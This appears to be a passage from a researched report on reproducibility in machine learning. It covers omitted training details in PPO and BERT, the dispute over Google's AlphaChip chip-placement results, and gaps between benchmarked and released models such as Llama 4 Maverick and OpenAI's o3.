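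The other mismatch is that the paper puts the centres of both macros and clusters at the centres of grid cells, while the code can place clusters anywhere. On Google's Ariane, each grid cell is about 10 micrometres wide, so moving a cluster to the nearest centre would shift it by at most 5 micrometres in each direction, or 1.4% of the chip's width. The commercial software later places all the standard cells from scratch, so the clusters' positions can affect the final layout only through the agent's reward. Judging from the design rather than from measurements, the effect is probably small.

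### When small details did change the result

Google trained its chip-placement agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm and a well-known example of this problem. Its inventors emphasised a clipping rule that stops any single update from changing the agent's behaviour too much. An older algorithm, TRPO, also limits each update, but with a more complicated calculation. PPO usually scored higher, and readers could reasonably have attributed the higher scores to the clipping.

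*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine techniques in PPO's code that the PPO paper barely discussed or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards and gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. The researchers built a version of PPO without these extras and a version of TRPO with them. On a simulated walking task, the extras raised PPO's score from about 2,700 to 3,300 and TRPO's from about 2,800 to 3,050. Without them, PPO was no better than TRPO. On a harder task with a humanoid body, TRPO beat PPO when both had the extras.

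The omitted steps therefore accounted for more of PPO's advantage than the clipping rule did. Leaving them out led readers to credit the wrong part of the method, unlike leaving out the starting positions in the chip placer.

The language model BERT, which Google released in 2018, shows that the same omission can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. According to its paper, BERT was trained with Adam, a standard algorithm that keeps running averages of recent gradients (how the loss changes with each weight) and of their squares. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam includes a correction for this, but BERT's released code left it out.

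Without Adam's bias correction, each update is too large by a factor of (1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t), where t is the step number. The factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 around step 12 and falls to 1.3 by step 1,000. BERT's original training took a million steps, so this hardly mattered. But people often fine-tune BERT, training it further on a small set of examples for one task. With 2,500 examples, batches of 32 and three passes through the data, training lasts about 234 steps, and the last update is still 2.2 times too large.

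Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned BERT on four small datasets with 50 random seeds each. Results were more stable and better on average when they restored Adam's bias correction, a step that BERT's version of the optimiser leaves out. Several popular libraries had copied the omission, so many researchers had presumably been blaming BERT for a problem in its optimiser. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They recommend combining the correction with a low learning rate and longer training, so the improvement from their full recipe can't be attributed to the correction alone.

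### Reinforcement learning for language models

The same problem arose when developers began using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method but did not release the training code. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the basic algorithm, GRPO, on a model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 30% on the AIME 2024 problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size.

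Yu and colleagues then added techniques one at a time. Ignoring answers that ran into the length limit raised the score to 36%, and three smaller changes together brought it to 42%. Finally, they skipped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since these give it nothing to learn from, and the score rose to 50%. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the techniques were added, and we can't infer from these results that DeepSeek used the same ones. But the results show that details a short description might leave out can add 20 points to the score.

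A single division can also change what a model learns. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues (2025) found that open-source programs for training language models with PPO divided each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's formula does not. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training can favour long wrong answers. GRPO includes the same division in its published formula. When the researchers removed it from GRPO, along with another scaling step, wrong answers became shorter but accuracy stayed about the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

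### Missing settings in breast-cancer screening

The effect of an omitted step is harder to measure when outsiders have neither the code nor the data. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a Google system on mammograms from the UK and the US. Compared with the original clinical decisions, the system reduced false alarms by 1.2 percentage points in the UK data and 5.7 in the US data. It also reduced missed cancers by 2.7 and 9.4 points, respectively. The researchers did not release the training code, which they said depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

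*Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) criticizes a paper for leaving out details of how its system was trained. The system combined three neural networks, and the paper did not give some of their training settings, such as how the learning rate changed over time. The paper also left out the settings for randomly altering the training images, which can considerably affect a model's performance. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that nobody could independently reproduce the training.

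McKinney and colleagues replied that much of the system used software that was already public. They were unwilling to release the system itself, partly because of unresolved questions about liability if people used it on patients. But they accepted part of the criticism and published an addendum with more details about how they trained the system.

The addendum made reimplementation easier, but neither side measured how much the missing settings affected accuracy. Doing so would require training the networks several times with different settings, on data that most outsiders could not get. The omissions don't mean the reported accuracy was wrong. A hospital could check the accuracy by running the finished system on new mammograms, without knowing how Google had trained it. It would need the training details to build its own version, or to find out why the system performed badly on a particular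 group of patients.

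## Did Google's chip-placement results hold up when others tested them?

Google's results mostly did not hold up on public chip designs. Outsiders who ran Google's released code usually got worse layouts than human experts or a commercial program produced. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, often did better too. Google's evidence for its method comes from its own chips, which outsiders can't examine. The two sets of results conflict less than people arguing about them suggest, because they come from different versions of the system and different chip designs.

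### Five years of dispute

Besides their headline result against human designers, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in 2021 that their method beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placer that treats components as electric charges that repel one another. The main events since then are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | *Nature* publishes the paper, with an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, one of its reviewers |
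| January 2022 | Google releases Circuit Training |
| February 2022 | A Google committee rejects "Stronger Baselines", an internal draft that disputes the results |
| 2022 | Google fires Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the draft's authors. The *Nature* authors correct their code-availability statement |
| February 2023 | Kahng's team in San Diego posts its first study |
| September 2023 | *Nature* adds a warning to the paper, and retracts Kahng's commentary the next day |
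| September 2024 | *Nature* removes the warning and publishes an addendum. Google releases a checkpoint and the name AlphaChip |
| November 2024 | Igor Markov publishes a critical article, and Google researchers reply |
| December 2025 | A peer-reviewed journal accepts the San Diego team's second study |

The paper originally offered its code on request, and according to the 2022 correction, the code is public. Markov objects in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that important parts are still missing, including the simulated-annealing program used as a baseline.

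Kahng had written in his commentary that the results "can indeed seem magical" to specialists, as Communications of the ACM reported. According to the retraction notice, described in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), he changed his assessment after publication. The day before the retraction, *Nature* warned readers that the performance claims "have been called into question" and that its editors were investigating.

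### A challenge from inside Google

Chatterjee, Markov and their co-authors argued in the draft "Stronger Baselines" that the *Nature* paper had made simulated annealing look weaker than it is. The *Nature* paper's annealing program could swap, shift and mirror macros. The draft's version could also move a macro to a new place or shuffle several. It started from an orderly layout, with the macros in a spiral around the edge or packed from one corner.

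Markov reports that the improved program usually reached a lower cost than Google's method, and sooner. The tests covered 20 blocks of Google's AI chips and 17 public IBM designs. The draft, written with access to Google's internal code, also reports that pre-training (practice on other chips before the real task) made little difference.

Goldie and colleagues say the committee decided that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that got much better results from the reinforcement-learning method and beat the draft's annealing program. If so, the draft's results for Google's method may have been poor because the method was run badly. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have the chip blocks.

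Outside researchers do have the IBM designs. The San Diego team used them in 2023 and also found that simulated annealing beat Google's method, although it wrote its annealing program from the draft's description and ran Google's released code without pre-training. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University used the team's results to compare placers on 18 designs. On average, Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce and simulated annealing used 17% more, according to *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM.

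One objection is that these designs are outdated. Markov replies that shrinking a layout shortens all its wires in proportion, so old designs are still a fair test of wire length. This is a good answer for wire length, but it doesn't cover congestion or timing.

### Google's objections to the 2023 study

The San Diego team's 2023 study added more modern designs, and human experts again usually beat Google's method. Goldie and colleagues replied that the team had not run the method described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues designed their second study to meet these objections:

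| | *Nature* paper | 2023 study | 2025 reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None | Google's checkpoint, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on the target chip | Up to 6 hours | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations, with repeats after failures |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or below | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

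Collectors are copies of the agent that make practice layouts, and the GPUs (graphics processors) use these layouts to update the neural network.

Stopping training early was a weakness of the 2023 study. Goldie and colleagues looked at the training curves for four of its six main test cases. The agent was still improving at the end of training in two cases, and training had gone wrong partway through in the other two, where Goldie and colleagues thought more time would probably have helped. For its second study, the 2023 team doubled the number of iterations and restarted training on the larger designs up to twice if it failed.

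The team still used half as many GPUs as the *Nature* paper. It defends this choice by citing a 2022 Google follow-up, which recommends the same batch size as the *Nature* paper and reaches it with eight GPUs. Goldie and colleagues cite the same follow-up as evidence that more GPUs produce better layouts, but the experiment they cite used at most eight.

The results on Google's own version of Ariane are better evidence about whether the team trained enough. Its runs reached proxy costs of 0.761 with the checkpoint and 0.772 without it, both lower than the 0.787 of Google's published run. The training was therefore adequate for that design, though larger designs might need more.

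The new 7 nm tests only partly address the objection about old technology, because most use an academic version of 7 nm technology rather than a manufacturer's. The team says its second study fully addresses all of Google's objections. That claim seems too strong, but the study is a much fairer test than the first.

### How AlphaChip did in the fairer test

Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in each of three technologies, for a total of nine cases. The designs were Ariane, BlackParrot (220 macros) and MemPool Group (324 macros).

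Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, all versions of MemPool Group. The team limited annealing to 12 hours, which may have been too short for the largest design.

Because the proxy cost is a poor guide to timing, the finished layouts matter more. These are the 7 nm results, with total negative slack shown as "lateness":

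| Design | Measure | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial placer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | Wire (m) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Ariane | Lateness (ns) | 105 | 141 | 146 | 82 |
| BlackParrot | Wire (m) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| BlackParrot | Lateness (ns) | 1,449 | 425 | 240 | 357 |
| MemPool Group | Wire (m) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| MemPool Group | Lateness (ns) | 629 | 941 | 225 | 193 |

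Human experts beat AlphaChip on all the final measures in five of the six cases on the two larger designs. In the sixth, AlphaChip's only advantage was about 0.05% less standard-cell area. AlphaChip did better on Ariane, where its 7 nm layout used 14% less wire than the human one, though its signals arrived later.

Cadence's commercial placer used 9% to 34% less wire than AlphaChip across the nine cases. Goldie and colleagues had called this kind of comparison unfair because the commercial software in the 2023 study was newer than their method and might have copied it. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested versions from 2019, 2020 and 2021 on the 7 nm Ariane. The 2019 version still used 13% less wire than AlphaChip, but it had more lateness.

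AlphaChip did best against annealing on timing. Cheng and colleagues count less total lateness for AlphaChip in six of the nine cases, although one of those wins seems to belong to an agent trained from scratch rather than the one that started from Google's checkpoint. Luck may also have played a part. On the 7 nm Ariane, total lateness was 105 ns for AlphaChip and 141 ns for annealing, but the team ran annealing with ten seeds on that design, and 141 ns was the worst of the ten results, five of which beat AlphaChip's.

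The team repeated AlphaChip's training only on this design, and only from scratch. Nine AlphaChip runs needed on average 12% more wire than the ten annealing runs, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. Average lateness was 160 ns for AlphaChip and 94 ns for annealing, but this gap is less certain because AlphaChip's timing varied widely from run to run.

AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, it used about 21,507 CPU-hours and annealing used 896, if one GPU counts as ten CPUs. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, those runs would cost roughly $2,100 and $36. AlphaChip's layout was not clearly better than annealing's, which needed 13% less wire but had twice the lateness. A better layout would have been worth $2,100 to a company designing a chip. The commercial placer used less than three CPU-hours and beat both on all five final measures.

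Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Cheng and colleagues built a 532-macro test by joining four copies of Google's Ariane. Annealing produced a layout with 12% less wire than AlphaChip's, and took 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189. The increase in size affected AlphaChip's results slightly less. AlphaChip used 3.7% more wire per copy than on a single Ariane, while annealing used 6.4% more.

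### Pre-training and unstable runs

Goldie and colleagues consider pre-training the key advantage of their method. They say that testing the method without it is like judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that has not been trained on any games. In their own experiment on Ariane, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained agent produced in six.

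Google's instructions had suggested to outsiders that pre-training was unnecessary. In January 2022, its guide to training on Ariane stated that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper. Google did not release a pre-trained checkpoint until 2024. Goldie and colleagues reply that anyone could have pre-trained an agent by running the code on several designs. Outsiders could have done so, but not with Google's 20 blocks.

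The second San Diego study suggests that pre-training matters mostly on large designs. On Ariane, agents took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without. On BlackParrot, the agent that started from Google's checkpoint produced layouts with 16% to 31% less wire than the one trained from scratch. On the 532-macro design, training from scratch failed three times, while agents with pre-training succeeded.

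The 2023 study therefore probably understated how well Google's method works on large designs. But this did not affect the ranking on BlackParrot, because annealing produced placements with less wire than the pre-trained agent did in all three technologies.

The team had less success when it tried to do the pre-training itself. It made practice designs by flipping a chip or shifting its external connections. For MemPool Group, pre-training at 45 nm worked with three or four practice designs but failed with five or seven, and at 12 nm it failed every time.

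Goldie and colleagues say that an agent improves when it practices on more blocks. The team's failures don't refute this, because the team stopped after 50 iterations and used variants of a single chip rather than 20 different blocks. But the failures suggest that outsiders would struggle to repeat Google's pre-training from the public instructions.

Training also fails unpredictably, even with an unchanged seed, and successful runs can differ widely. The team trained three agents on the 7 nm Ariane with the same seed, and total lateness was 164, 228 and 355 ns. Someone who compares one AlphaChip run with one run of another method could easily get a different winner by repeating the comparison.

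### Google's evidence from its own chips

The second Google team's replications make it less likely that the *Nature* results came from a programming mistake by the first team. They are weaker evidence that the comparisons were fair, because an exact repeat of the experiments would also repeat any weak baselines.

Google's blind comparison on 20 of its own blocks addresses fairness more directly. Seven experts reviewed the engineers' rankings, and Google's method came first most often, followed by human experts and then the two commercial placers. The comparison used real blocks in modern technology, which the public tests lack. But Google ran the comparison itself and did not include simulated annealing.

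Google has also used the layouts in products. Goldie and colleagues list AlphaChip layouts in three of Google's AI chips (10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium) and 7 in its Axion processors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that in all three AI chips, AlphaChip's layouts needed less wire on average than those of Google's own designers. It adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips. Mirhoseini and Goldie's *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement* (2022) also mentions Pixel phones.

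Markov suspects that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using a tool because it made the tool itself. Many blocks don't limit a chip's speed, so a company could give them slightly worse layouts without much harm. Goldie and colleagues call this suspicion absurd. They say that AI chips are a multibillion-dollar project for Google, and that the chip team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts on the measurements.

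Google is unlikely to have knowingly put bad layouts into 50 blocks of its most important chips, but a method that needs less computing might have produced layouts at least as good.

### Production use and public benchmarks answer different questions

A working chip shows that its layouts were good enough to manufacture. Finding out whether AlphaChip was the best method available requires running strong alternatives on the same blocks. Public benchmarks allow that comparison, but their designs may not resemble Google's.

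AlphaChip could be useful at Google and still do worse than other methods on public benchmarks. Google can pre-train it on blocks from earlier chips, run it many times and keep the best layout. A researcher who tries it once on an unfamiliar processor gets few of these advantages. According to *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, pre-training improved quality in Google's follow-up paper only when the training blocks were earlier versions of the same design. If Google mostly uses AlphaChip on revised blocks, both sets of results could be right, but they would support a narrower claim than the one in *Nature*, which was about chips the agent had not seen before.

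The number of layouts that Google adopted is hard to interpret without knowing how many it rejected. If four equally good methods competed for 100 blocks, each would win about 25, and its developers could truthfully announce 25 layouts in production. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip's share of blocks and its margin over human experts grew with each generation, which is more informative. But outsiders can't verify either trend without the blocks, the competing layouts and their measurements.

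Google could give outsiders much better evidence by running AlphaChip on public designs with as much computing power and pre-training as it considers necessary. In 2024, Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and did not get any. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people can't say Google's claims are wrong, but that the company could have published this evidence.

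### What has changed since the reassessment?

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by outsiders. Other researchers, including Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, had replicated the annealing results from Cheng's team. These replications independently support the annealing side of the comparison, but most public AlphaChip results still come from a single laboratory.

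*PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, August 2026) still described AlphaChip's reproducibility as debated. It cites the ChiPBench benchmark, in which six other AI placers all produced worse chips than a conventional placer that follows the structure of the design. Markov says that ChiPBench's developers could not provide results for Google's method, so the benchmark can't settle whether AlphaChip works.

Chen and Han also tested how early in the design process a layout's final timing can be predicted. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and ran each layout through the whole process. Wire length, estimated straight after placement, had almost no correlation with the final delay of the slowest signal (−0.03 on average). After global routing, which plans the rough path of each wire, the correlation between the estimated and final delay was 0.86. Running the process through global routing took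 12 minutes per layout, while the full process took 3.7 hours.

They then trained a neural network to predict the timing after global routing and used its predictions to adjust layouts. On five circuits not used in training, these adjustments reduced the worst lateness by 22% and total lateness by 51% compared with the conventional placer. So machine learning may well be useful for placing macros, even if Google's method does not beat its rivals. Chen and Han's correlations don't directly test Google's cost function, which also includes density and congestion.

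### Allegations of misconduct

In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, Chatterjee (2023) accuses Google of wrongfully firing him and breaking a California whistleblower-protection law. According to Retraction Watch, he alleges that the company made fraudulent claims about its chip-placement method while trying to commercialise it. Markov says the lawsuit also alleges that Google had got better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper to *Nature*. That would be hard to reconcile with Google's account of its blind comparison, and the internal records of both tests are not public.

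Chatterjee made these allegations under oath, but Goldie and colleagues deny any fraud. They quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". The court refused Google's request to dismiss the case because Chatterjee had plausibly described retaliation. That decision did not establish that the research was fraudulent, and accounts from 2026 mention no ruling on the research itself.

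Markov's own accusations include cherry-picking, misreporting and "likely data contamination", meaning that the agent may have been trained on blocks too similar to those in the test. He bases the last accusation mainly on the follow-up paper's finding about earlier versions of the same design. That finding justifies asking for the training blocks, but it is not evidence that the *Nature* experiments were contaminated. Goldie and colleagues deny all three accusations and point out that he never describes a specific case of cherry-picking.

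*Nature*'s investigation ended in favour of Goldie and colleagues. They say that it included a second round of peer review, and they quote an editor's message of April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The editor chose an addendum over a formal correction. Markov objects that the addendum doesn't address the main concerns and adds results for only one more proprietary block. *Nature*'s decision counts against the misconduct claims, but it can't replace an independent test of performance, and it predates the second San Diego study.

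Nearly everyone involved has something at stake. Google's researchers are defending their best-known chip-design work, and the two lead authors have since founded a company, Ricursive. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the methods that Google's researchers claimed to beat in the *Nature* paper. Markov disclosed in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Kahng had supervised his doctorate.

Goldie and colleagues say that Markov's article treats "Stronger Baselines" as one of two separate evaluations of Google's method without mentioning that he co-wrote it. They also say that he left out his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* also identifies him as a Synopsys scientist. The ACM, which published his article, has since attached an expression of concern and is investigating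 its content and disclosures. Markov's article contains no new experiments, so the validity of the San Diego team's measurements does not depend on it.

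## Is the model that was tested the model that was released?

Part of the dispute over AlphaChip is about which version people tested. The same problem affects language models. A developer usually announces a model and its scores together, and readers assume that the scores belong to the model they can use. The headline result may instead come from:

- a different checkpoint, often an earlier one
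- a variant tuned to do well on one test
- the same model with much more computation per question
- the same model with private tools and prompts around it, which can matter as much as the 9.5-point gap between two sets of tools for Claude Opus 4.5 described earlier

Users can sometimes compensate for the last two by paying for more computation or building better tools, but they can't compensate for a checkpoint or variant that the developer never released.

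### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertises a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That was the second-highest score on the site.

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses a statistical model to turn these votes into scores, and only the gap between two models' scores determines how often one is expected to beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

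The experimental version differed from the one people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With LMArena's optional score adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

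The Decoder warns that neighbouring models often have very similar scores, so ranks can exaggerate the gap between them. But a 30-place drop is large, and the adjustment for style accounts for only three of those places. The adjustment probably misses some of the ways the tuning pleased voters, such as the tone of the answers.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that the one on LMArena was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said users saw uneven quality because some services had not yet set up the models properly. Improper setup may explain some complaints about the downloadable version, but it can't explain the whole gap between the two versions on LMArena, because they were different models.

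LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of the one it submitted. But LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The wording in Meta's announcement was accurate, but a reader could easily think the released model had scored 1417.

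Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as telling the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, the scores that Meta published for a single Llama 4 model may have come from more than one. This is one insider's account, and the quoted remarks do not identify the benchmarks.

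LMArena promised to change its policy, and its current rules cover this case. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use now or will be able to use within two weeks. If a model is not yet public, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* provides for removing a model from the leaderboard if the two differ. It also lets developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) for testing a public model. The sentence allowing this is missing from a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

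### Testing many variants in private

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified which company each anonymous model belonged to. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on the site's separate image leaderboard.

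Developers could test these variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Suppose every variant's true score is 1200 and each test is off by 10 points, upwards or downwards with equal probability. If two variants are tested and only the higher score is published, that score is 1210 unless both errors are downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is therefore 0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205, five points above the true score.

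Real errors vary in size. A score with a 95% confidence interval of ±20 points, which is about what Singh and colleagues got for the model in their own experiment, has a standard error of about 10. If the errors follow a bell curve and the variants are equally good, the best score will on average exceed the true one by these amounts:

| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
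| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first ten variants. The inflation is proportional to the sampling error, so four times as many votes per variant would halve it.

To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't address the criticism that a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

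In practice the variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests, and these scored 1059 and 1097. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so one version probably suited the site's voters better. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the developer then releases that model, part of its lead is real. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The best of 27 would then score about 28 points above the average variant, about half from real quality and half from luck.

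The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their figures for it conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. Arena objects that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the scores would vary. The objection is fair, because a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times the measurement error in the experiment with identical copies.

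Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is half the figure in the table above, and would fit an error of about 5 points per score instead of 10. Arena adds that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. If luck has raised a score by 20 points and the model then collects as many new votes as it had in testing, the combined score is inflated by 10 points. With nine times as many new votes, the inflation is 2 points. However, developers tend to announce a score at launch, when the inflation is greatest.

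Luck of this size can't explain the experimental Maverick's lead over the released model. In the two Cohere experiments, there was roughly one other model for every four points. At that density, 30 places would be about 120 points, although models aren't evenly spaced on the leaderboard. Tuning for the site's voters probably mattered much more than picking the luckiest of 27 variants.

Private testing also gives developers data for that tuning, because they see the prompts that users send to their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of data from the site and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions that resembles the site's. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with none of the data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. Arena points out that ArenaHard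 has only 500 questions and that a language model, not a person, judges the answers. The experiment shows that such data can help a lot on a similar test, but it doesn't show how many points the data would add on the leaderboard.

It is harder to tell whether Arena favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test them. It also said that, counting image models, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Those nine include the variants Cohere submitted for the study.

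Arena still allows developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. It now marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. This reduces the inflation over time, but outsiders don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3 on 20 December 2024. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reported that day that the headline results included a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025. Crouse's *OpenAI’s o3* (2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, published its own result of about 10% for the released model on 18 April.

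Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for differences between its results and OpenAI's: better tools around the model, more computation, and a different set of problems. A fourth possibility is that the models themselves differed.

OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. If Epoch kept all the older problems when it enlarged the set, this difference would not explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the older 180, and the released model would also have solved all ten of the problems that Epoch had made public and left out of its test, it would have solved only 39 of the 180, or 22%.

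With more computation, a model can answer a question many times and submit its most common answer. Suppose it gets a problem right 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt usually fails, but in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 19 times and the most common wrong one about six, so the submitted answer will almost always be right.

In OpenAI's charts for o1, the previous model, solid bars show single attempts and shaded areas show a majority vote over 64 attempts, according to Interconnects. OpenAI's December results for o3 also included a lower figure that matches Epoch's 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. If the o3 chart followed the same convention, OpenAI's and Epoch's results for single attempts roughly agreed, and the 25% came from extra computation. That seems the most likely explanation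 for much of the gap, but it relies on a convention from an earlier chart.

Epoch let models reason and run Python code, up to a fixed number of tokens. In November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to 1,000,000, because models were increasingly running out of tokens, so the limit in April was presumably about 100,000. OpenAI could use a higher limit and better tools in its own tests, in which Epoch was not involved.

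The clearest evidence that the model changed comes from a different test, ARC-AGI-1, in which solvers must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried both versions. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, which it had fine-tuned for chat and other products.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
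|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low computation (6 samples per puzzle) | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High computation (1,024 samples per puzzle) | 88% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |

Raising the number of samples from 6 to 1,024 increased the preview's score by 12 points. The released model's medium score is 23 points below the preview's lower score, but the change of model may not account for the whole gap. The released model used less computation than the preview did at its lower setting. OpenAI also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model on it directly. At the medium setting, the released model returned 93 of 100 answers. ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong, which could have lowered the score by at most seven points.

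The released model also had a high setting, at which it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The easier puzzles tended to finish first, so this isn't a fair comparison with the preview's score, although the two are close. The score on all 100 puzzles could be anywhere from 30%, if every missing answer is counted as wrong, to 93%, if every one is counted as right. ARC Prize sensibly left the result off its leaderboard.

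The preview's high setting cost more than $1,000 per puzzle, so it was never a realistic product. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said around the time of the release that the company had optimised the production version for speed and real-world use, and that its benchmark results might therefore differ. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but people had already spent four months associating the name "o3" with a score of 25%.

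OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see all but a holdout set of 50. A developer with access to the questions could tune a model for them, but the gap between 25% and 10% is not evidence that OpenAI did so, since computation could have produced it. Comparing the preview's scores on the holdout set and on the other questions would be more informative.

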